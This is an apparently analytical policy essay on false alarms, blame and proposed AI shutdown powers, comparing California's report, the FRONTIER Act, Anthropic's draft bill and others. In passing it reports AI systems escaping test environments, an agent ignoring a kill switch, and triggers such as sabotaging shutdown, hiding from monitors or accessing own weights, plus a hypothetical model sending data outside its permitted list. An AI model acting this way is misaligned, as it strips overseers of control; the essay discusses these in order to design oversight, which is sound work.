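The Legislative Analyst's Office also wants the governor to submit a report after each emergency. Such a report is useful, but it can't replace an independent review because the governor would be reporting on their own use of the powers. The office saw no sign that the response slowed when the state gave lawmakers extra information about COVID-19 and the Los Angeles fires of January 2025.

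### Why one outcome is a poor test

Suppose an official raises ten alarms, each when the true chance of danger is 10%, and the dangers are independent. If each alarm leads to a short pause that is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, he is right to raise all ten. There is still about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that every one proves false.

If his alarms all depend on one disputed theory about how models behave, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the chance that all ten are false is 90%.

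A careless official might raise alarms when the chance of danger is only 0.1%. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks an official is equally likely to be careless or careful. One false alarm raises the chance that he is careless only from 50% to 53%. Ten in a row raise it to 74%, and it takes 29 in a row to reach 95%. An official who raises one serious alarm every two years would need more than 50 years to raise that many.

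### Scoring a series of probabilities

Reviewers can learn more, and sooner, if the official writes down a probability each time. They can group his entries by the probability he gave and compare the number of real dangers he implied with the number that investigators found. Here is an invented record of 170 alerts:

| Probability he wrote | Alerts | Real dangers implied | Real dangers found |
|---|---|---|---|
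| 2% | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 4 |

His lower estimates fit the results well, but he seems to exaggerate when he is worried. If each of the 20 alerts in the last row had a 50% chance of being dangerous, investigators would have found four or fewer real dangers only about 0.6% of the time.

Estimates can match the overall rate of real dangers without helping anyone decide which alerts to act on. Investigators found 11 real dangers among the 170 alerts, or 6.5%, so someone who wrote 6.5% every time would have matched that rate. Reviewers should therefore also check whether the real dangers received higher estimates than the false alarms.

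The Brier score rewards both qualities, and a lower score is better. The officer in the table scores 0.137, which is worse than the 0.121 he would have got by writing 6.5% every time, because his exaggeration outweighed his ability to tell the alerts apart. If he had written 20% instead of 50% on the worrying ones, he would have scored 0.116.

Serious AI emergencies are too rare to fill such a table, so companies need to score minor alerts and exercises too. In an exercise, the organisers know the correct answer. They could plant 20 simulated break-ins among a year's ordinary alerts and record the probability that duty officers give each one. Staff who expect simulations may dismiss a real break-in as another test, so they should have to take the same first steps even when they suspect a test.

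Scoring also requires someone to investigate a sample of the alerts that officers dismissed. Otherwise an officer who assigns 1% to every alert might look accurate because nobody checked. Even a deserved good score is limited evidence of how well an officer would judge a potential catastrophe, since someone who is good at judging odd network traffic may be poor at judging whether a model is deceiving its developer.

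### Tornado warnings and crying wolf

Officials may worry that people stop listening after too many false alarms. American tornado warnings offer a large test of this "cry wolf" effect. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of warnings over the previous five years were false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurred in the warned area during the warned time.

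For years, the National Weather Service reduced false alarms and missed tornadoes at the same time. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance rose from about a quarter to about two thirds by the early 2000s, while the false-alarm ratio slowly fell.

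In 2012 the service shortened its standard warnings and apparently began to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm ratio fell, but forecasters also missed more tornadoes. They warned of 70% in advance in 2011, but only about 50% from 2013 to 2016. Average notice fell from 18.8 minutes before the change to 15.6 minutes after it. Detection fell most for weak tornadoes, so the drop probably did less harm than one would guess from the totals.

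Issuing fewer false alarms can mean missing more tornadoes. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found a large effect, and Trainor and colleagues also found one. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not.

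| Study | Evidence | Where the false-alarm ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries from US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, for a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 telephone interviews after 17 weather events, 2008–2010 | People were less likely to have protected themselves |
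| Lim and colleagues | Four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states, 2016 | No detectable difference in whether people said they had protected themselves |

The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which matter most, but they had to infer that people had ignored warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that their statistical model missed. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done within the past month, when memories were fresh, but only 11% of the households they tried to contact took part. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of earlier tornadoes. Neither survey could include people who had died.

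Lim and colleagues may also have had trouble detecting an effect. Their respondents' counties had an average false-alarm ratio of 87% to 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. The average county had only about 13 warnings in that time, so one or two tornadoes could change its ratio a lot, and such noise tends to hide a real effect.

People also don't seem to know how often their local warnings are false. Respondents in the 2016 surveys guessed 39% on average, and their guesses did not correlate with the true figures. Trainor and colleagues also found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed. People may react to each false alarm without keeping count, but the mismatch between belief and fact is a reason to suspect that some other difference between counties explains part of the apparent effect.

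Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have protected themselves. This may be because people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

The public may forgive a false alarm if the reasons for it were good. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a justified warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning without good cause. In the 2016 surveys, 58% said they would be more likely to follow warnings after a false alarm, although 44% said they would be more critical of them. Answers about hypothetical warnings are weak evidence of what people will do.

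The studies suggest that false alarms may do some damage, but many people keep responding even when three in four warnings are false. But sheltering from a tornado is quick, and people in the areas studied know that tornadoes are real. Staff at an AI company might see 50 needless pauses and never a disaster, so they could lose patience much sooner.

### Blame as a check on power

A serious objection to protecting officials from blame is that fear of blame may be what stops them from using emergency powers without good reason. Those powers can let them close businesses or shut down a company's main product. If officials have immunity and can shift blame to a committee, the public may have no other way to restrain them.

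After COVID-19, legislatures in 15 American states reduced their governors' emergency powers, and a court did so in Michigan, according to Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*. These 16 states contain about 43% of the US population. Kentucky limited emergencies to 30 days and Montana to 21 unless the legislature extends them. Pennsylvania's voters approved a 21-day limit by about 52% to 48% in May 2021, and the legislature then ended the state's COVID-19 emergency.

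Supporters of legislative termination argued that governors had used laws meant for hurricanes and floods to govern alone through a long pandemic. Legislators normally set economic policy, but they had little say when governors closed businesses. Passing ordinary bills did not always help, since governors could veto them. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed about a dozen bills that would have weakened his administration's orders, and the legislature could not override him.

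Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks the new limits went too far. Many state legislators work part-time and may be unable to meet before an emergency expires. He would instead require the legislature to meet if an emergency lasts longer than, say, 30 or 60 days, unless its leaders waive the meeting. Lawmakers could then change particular measures, but the emergency would continue if they failed to agree. He would also let voters decide whether to continue an emergency that had lasted about six months.

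The main difference is that if the legislature does nothing, the emergency ends under the new limits but continues under Schwab's proposal. His proposal is safer during a wildfire, but it does less to restrain a governor who can veto whatever the session passes. It may also need a constitutional amendment in some states, since Indiana's supreme court struck down a law that let the legislature call itself into session during an emergency.

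Neither side has much evidence about results. Schwab illustrates the danger of short limits with invented cases, such as a Montana wildfire still burning when the 21 days run out. He leaves future research to test whether the limits have weakened real responses. NEMA shares his concern, but its members run the agencies that use these powers. The legislators had political motives too, since many of the fights were between Republican legislatures and Democratic governors.

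For AI, the default could depend on how much harm the measure does. A short pause could continue until the overseers meet, but a long shutdown could end unless they approve it, because otherwise their failure to act might ruin a company. In both cases the meeting should be automatic, since California's experience suggests that overseers may not meet on their own initiative.

### Alarms against rivals and opponents

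Some people may benefit from a false alarm. A politician might want to punish a company that supported his opponent. A company might gain customers if officials suspend a rival's model for a month, and if it has nothing to lose by making a report, it has a reason to report dangers it doesn't believe in. Officials could then have as much trouble finding the serious reports as investigators do when banks report too much.

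Officials with better motives can also misuse an alarm. In March 2019 California's governor declared an emergency so that officials could suspend environmental permit requirements and speed up 35 forestry projects meant to reduce wildfire risk. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that there was no active emergency and that the governor could have asked for an urgent bill. The projects may well have been worthwhile, but an official who gets used to declaring emergencies to speed things up could do it for worse reasons.

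A warning given from a bad motive can still be correct. A competitor, for example, may have the skill to find a flaw that everyone else missed. Officials should therefore have someone independent repeat the test, and keep the pause if the result is confirmed. They should also run the same test on other companies' models. An official who suspends one model but not two others with the same result should have to explain why.

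Someone who abuses an alarm can lose legal protection even if the pause continues. For AI alarms, the acts that forfeit protection could include inventing a result, hiding a test result that contradicted the alarm, and concealing a financial interest.

### Was a false alarm reckless or reasonable?

Reviewers can use these questions after an alarm proves false. They should answer them from what the official knew at the time, however much the alarm cost.

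- Did he write down a probability before he knew the outcome, and did the evidence support it?
- Was that probability high enough for the step he took? With the invented losses used earlier, 5% justifies a short pause but not a shutdown.
- Did he make the checks he had time for? An hour may allow only a phone call, while a week allows a second test.
- Did he consider a cheaper step and have a good reason to reject it?
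- Would he have done the same to a company he favored?
- Did he narrow or end the alarm when the evidence changed?
- Have his earlier estimates been accurate? If he was honest but often exaggerates, he needs training or a different job more than he needs punishment.

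## How proposed AI shutdown powers would distribute blame

The US government used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it had no power designed for stopping a dangerous AI model. By December there were four prominent proposals to create such a power. The proposals differ in who would make the decision, and whoever made it would take much of the blame for a needless or late order.

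### Where the proposals stand

Only one of the four proposals has reached a legislature as a bill. California's is a set of recommendations. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked for them in September, two years after he vetoed a bill containing some of the same measures. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Legislators could propose bills based on it from 7 December, according to CalMatters, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

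Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, and it went to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require companies to report more incidents. They mention no change to the bill's emergency powers, so the July text is still the best guide to those. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

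Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. The SAFE AI Act is only an outline, which three House members released on 19 November while still collecting comments on the wording.

The table compares the four. The FRONTIER column is based on the July text and its sponsors' summary, and the others on official announcements, press reports and a law firm's summary. "Not stated" means these sources do not cover the point.

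| | California report | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the danger | Developers and licensed evaluators | Developers and licensed evaluators | Developers and registered evaluators | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Who decides | State officials, if the company can't or won't act | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Not stated |
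| Evidence needed | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| Deadline for reporting | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if an incident threatens lives | 72 hours for evaluators | Not stated |
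| Does the order come before court review? | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Who gets immunity | Not stated | Licensed evaluators | Not stated | Not stated |
| What officials must record | Not stated | Facts, reasons, restrictions and conditions for ending them | Not stated, though they must put evidence to the judge | Not stated |
| What review follows | A court challenge and a state investigation | A hearing, a court challenge and reports to Congress | Not stated | "Due process", without details |

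The SAFE AI column is nearly empty because the public statements give few details. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" but does not name the official who would use it.

### Acting first or asking a judge first

A California proposal would let officials stop an AI model before a judge reviews the evidence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw it once the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

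The state would step in only if the company failed or refused to contain the danger, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the report. Letting the company act first is sensible, because its staff can isolate a model faster than any official. But a company that says it is still investigating has neither acted nor clearly refused, and an official who fears blame could accept that answer for days.

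The case for ordering a shutdown before hearing legal arguments is that an escaped model can do damage while lawyers prepare them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It warns that without authority to act, people could lose sight of how AI is developing and lose control of it.

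Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need the agreement of a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The draft would forbid every other federal department, agency and officer to suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The June suspension is the best argument for requiring officials to ask a judge first. The Institute for Law & AI argues that, even if the export controls were justified, the government had to improvise with powers of doubtful legality and gave Anthropic no due process. Anthropic also had reason to fear a hostile official, since the same administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. Having a judge ask for evidence gives a company some protection against an official who wants to punish it.

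Critics object mainly to the draft's high threshold and to who wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it. An Anthropic spokesperson answered in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

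The threshold applies to the harm a model threatens to cause, so a judge can act before anyone dies. It is still hard to meet. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed caused damage on this scale. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the next incident was about to cause that much damage.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the two bills differ more in whether a judge or an official decides. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days, on a preliminary determination. He would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too close. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would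 require a new finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, instead of the company having to prove that its model was safe.

An order under the FRONTIER Act could be limited to one group of users, one purpose or one means of access, and it would have to describe any fix that would remove the danger. Under these rules, the secretary could have restricted only hacking-related uses of Anthropic's models in June, though the bill's July text would not have required him to try that first.

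The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from July, would set a lower threshold for shutdown orders, which the Homeland Security secretary would issue. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring systems, gained unauthorized access to its own weights, or caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior. Most of these triggers are events that would already have happened, so officials would not have to predict a catastrophe. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and records, so even a full shutdown would be partly reversible.

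### One person who has to ask

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend on the secretary of commerce. If he does nothing, no judge can act under Anthropic's draft, and no other federal official can restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. This makes blame for a missed warning easier to assign, because the secretary can't say that he was waiting for another agency. But it also lets one reluctant person block action under either proposal.

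The secretary may have strong reasons to be reluctant, since the president can dismiss him. In September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax". A secretary who raised a false alarm would embarrass himself and contradict the president. But the same administration suspended two models in June over what may have been a minor flaw, so overreaction is also a danger.

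The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to explain issuing an order, but apparently not refusing to issue one. For each order, he must give the facts and his main reasons in a written finding, and Congress receives the order. The sponsors' summary describes no duty to explain why he rejected an evaluator's warning, and no deadline for deciding. He must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement. If the under secretary wanted an order and the secretary did not, the public might never learn of the disagreement. Requiring the secretary to sign a refusal within, say, 24 hours would fix this.

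The penalties also help enforce orders without giving officials any reason to issue them. A company that violates an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

The new office would also need enough staff to judge a warning quickly, because an official without expert staff will find it easier to believe the company. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for creating the under secretary in a single line of its definitions and then giving the post a long list of duties.

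California's officials might have different incentives because they answer to a governor instead of the president. If they could order a shutdown themselves, a reluctant secretary in Washington could not stop them. The July FRONTIER text would stop states from adding obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it does not list shutdown orders. So California might keep the power to stop a model while losing the reports it would need to decide when to use that power. Trahan's new version would avoid this problem by leaving stricter state laws in force.

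### Evaluators and their duty to warn

The FRONTIER Act comes close to Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside each AI company, where they could see a danger early. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The requirement would also cover models used only internally.

The lead assessor would have to sign each report, and the evaluator would send it to the government and the company at the same time so the company could not soften it first. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this division of labor because it uses the industry's specialists and lets the Commerce Department intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent.

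The requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The secretary could suspend a smaller company's model but might have no evaluator inside the company to warn him.

An evaluator would have to refer a model to the secretary within 72 hours of determining that the company's safeguards were inadequate and that this posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The 72 hours begin only when the evaluator reaches that conclusion. An evaluator who puts the danger at 10% has not reached it, and can keep investigating without breaking the rule. Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness, because its 72 hours begin when the evaluator completes the assessment. A duty to report any estimate above a stated probability would be harder to postpone.

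The FRONTIER Act's immunity seems to protect evaluators more when they miss a disaster than when they raise a false alarm. It bars claims for losses connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries that the evaluator caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. But if an evaluator's warning leads to a needless suspension, no catastrophe has materialized, so the company might still be able to sue. An immunity that mainly covers missed warnings makes people slower to raise an alarm.

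The licensing rules create the opposite incentive. An evaluator must lose its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. Reporting a weakness therefore protects the evaluator's business, but the rule could also encourage evaluators to list every conceivable weakness, as banks do when reporting suspicious transactions. The better remedy is to add immunity for evaluators' good-faith warnings.

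Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the amount did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes this as a conflict of interest. A company could still choose a more agreeable evaluator the next year, which is why California's panel suggested that state officials assign the evaluators.

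### A 10% chance that a model has got out

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a large Californian developer sees that a model in an internal test has sent data to an address outside the permitted list. She estimates a 10% chance that the model has gained unauthorised access to outside computers. The company's engineers blame the transfer on a faulty tool and want to continue the test.

With the losses used earlier, a 10% chance justifies a short pause but not a shutdown, so the best response is a quick, narrow restriction.

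A combined design could produce one as follows:

1. Any estimate of 5% or more from an evaluator or duty officer automatically convenes five people on call, none of whom works for a developer.
2. Each writes down a probability and reasons before hearing the others.
3. Two votes start a 72-hour restriction. The model loses access to outside networks, but the company keeps its weights and logs, and its other models continue to run.
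4. Extending the restriction takes three votes and a judge's approval. Otherwise it ends automatically.

The next table shows what would happen to the evaluator's warning under the combined design, California's proposal and Anthropic's draft. All the times are assumptions except the 72 hours Anthropic's draft allows for reporting and the 72-hour limit in the combined design. Another assumption is that the officials and the judge accept her evidence.

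| Hour | California report | Anthropic's draft | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She warns the company | She warns the company | She warns the company and the five members |
| 3 | The company refuses to stop the test | The company refuses to stop the test | Two members vote to restrict the model, and the restriction begins |
| 4 | She warns the state | She keeps investigating | All five file their reasons |
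| 10 | Officials cut the model off from outside networks | | |
| 24 | | She concludes that the risk is imminent, which starts the 72 hours | The company can ask a judge to lift the restriction |
| 34 | The company asks a judge to suspend the order | | |
| 58 | The judge rules while the order stays in force | | |
| 70 | | | The members vote on whether to extend the restriction |
| 75 | | | The restriction ends unless three members and a judge have agreed to extend it |
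| 96 | | She reports to Commerce at the deadline | |
| 120 | | Commerce asks a judge for an order | |
| 144 | | The judge orders a suspension | |

Suppose again that a missed danger does 50 units of damage, spread evenly over ten days, and that a restriction stops the damage. If the chance of escape is 10%, each day of delay adds 0.5 units of expected loss. The expected loss before anyone acts is about 0.06 units in the combined design, 0.2 in California's and 3 in Anthropic's. A needless two-week pause loses 0.5 units, so a needless three-day restriction would lose only about 0.1.

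The court could be much faster. If the evaluator reported immediately, Commerce filed at hour 18 and the judge ruled at hour 30, the expected loss would be about 0.6 units. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in other kinds of cases, but accounts of Anthropic's draft do not mention such an order.

The threshold is a bigger obstacle than the timetable. The evaluator sees a 10% chance of a break-in, but if only one break-in in 20 would cause a billion-dollar disaster, the chance of a disaster is 0.5%, and a judge could reasonably say that it is not imminent. The secretary would face the same difficulty under the FRONTIER Act. California's wording fits the case better because a serious risk of losing control is enough by itself, though officials might disagree about whether 10% counts as serious or whether the evaluator's evidence is compelling.

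In the combined design, the first 72 hours give investigators time to gather evidence. Suppose they examine the outside computers with a method that is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not there was a break-in. If they find signs of a break-in, the chance that there was one rises from 10% to about 68%, which is enough to justify even a shutdown. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%, and the members should let the restriction end.

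None of these orders would necessarily recall a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models on independent servers are hard to disable. The report recommends that developers prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and that independent testers regularly check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that ignored a "kill switch" until staff intervened by hand, so these tests are worth doing before anyone depends on shutdown powers.

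### Who would take the blame

| | If the model had got out | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| California report | The company's managers, for refusing to stop the test, and state officials if they waited | The official who signed the order |
| Anthropic's draft | Possibly nobody in particular, if everyone met the legal deadlines | Commerce, for asking, and the judge if he agreed |
| Combined design | The company's managers, and any member whose written reasons for voting no were poor | Mainly the people who wrote the rule |

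These expectations affect whether anyone would act on the evaluator's warning. The official in the earlier example would order a shutdown only if the chance of danger reached 40%, but he would order a short pause at about 8%. A Californian official with the same thresholds would do nothing at 10% if he thought the law offered only a shutdown, even though it let him act immediately. The duty to use the least restrictive measure could therefore make California's officials act sooner, although it looks like a limit on their power.

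A judge's approval would also protect an official after a false alarm. Suppose it cut the commerce secretary's blame for a needless suspension from 4 units to 1. After a disaster, he could also say that the court had required strong evidence, which might cut his blame for a missed danger from 6 units to 4. He would then ask for an order at a 20% chance of danger, which is half the level at which the Californian official would order a shutdown alone but still too high for this case. A court-first law could make officials ask earlier even though the order came later.

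Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator, the Commerce secretary and the judge could all have defended themselves if the model had got out. The evaluator used the 72 hours the law allowed, Commerce needed a day to prepare, and the judge applied a high threshold set by Congress. People might fairly blame Congress for setting the threshold, or Anthropic for proposing it, but that blame would not have made anyone act sooner.

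In the combined design, suppose the five members put the chance of a break-in at 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 15%, and each expects 0.5 units of blame for a needless restriction and 6 for a missed danger. Only the last two would vote to restrict the model, but their two votes are enough. Under majority rule, the model would have kept running because the other three feared blame, even though they also put the danger above the 1% that makes a short pause worthwhile.

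If the model had not escaped, the two members who voted yes could cite their reasons and point out that, at a probability of 10%, nine in ten restrictions will be unnecessary. Good-faith immunity should cover them and the evaluator. The three who voted no would also have to defend their record, and reviewers could ask why a member who recorded a 5% probability preferred not to act. The company would bear most of the loss from a false alarm, which is a reason to pay its direct costs from a common fund.

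The combined design also has weaknesses. An evaluator under pressure could give an estimate of 4% to stay below the trigger, so reviewers would need to examine a sample of the estimates just under it. Five qualified people would have to be available at any hour, and many of the best-qualified work for developers. Two members who distrusted a company could keep restricting its models for three days at a time. Requiring new evidence for a second restriction would limit this, as would publishing how each member's estimates compared with the results.

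Congress could build most of this design from the July FRONTIER text, which already allows narrow orders, written reasons and expiry dates. It would need to add a trigger based on a stated probability, an initial restriction that two people could impose without the secretary, a duty to explain refusals, and immunity for evaluators whose honest warnings prove false. California's legislators could make similar changes when they write a bill. They would also have to specify which official signs the order, because it is not yet clear who would be blamed.
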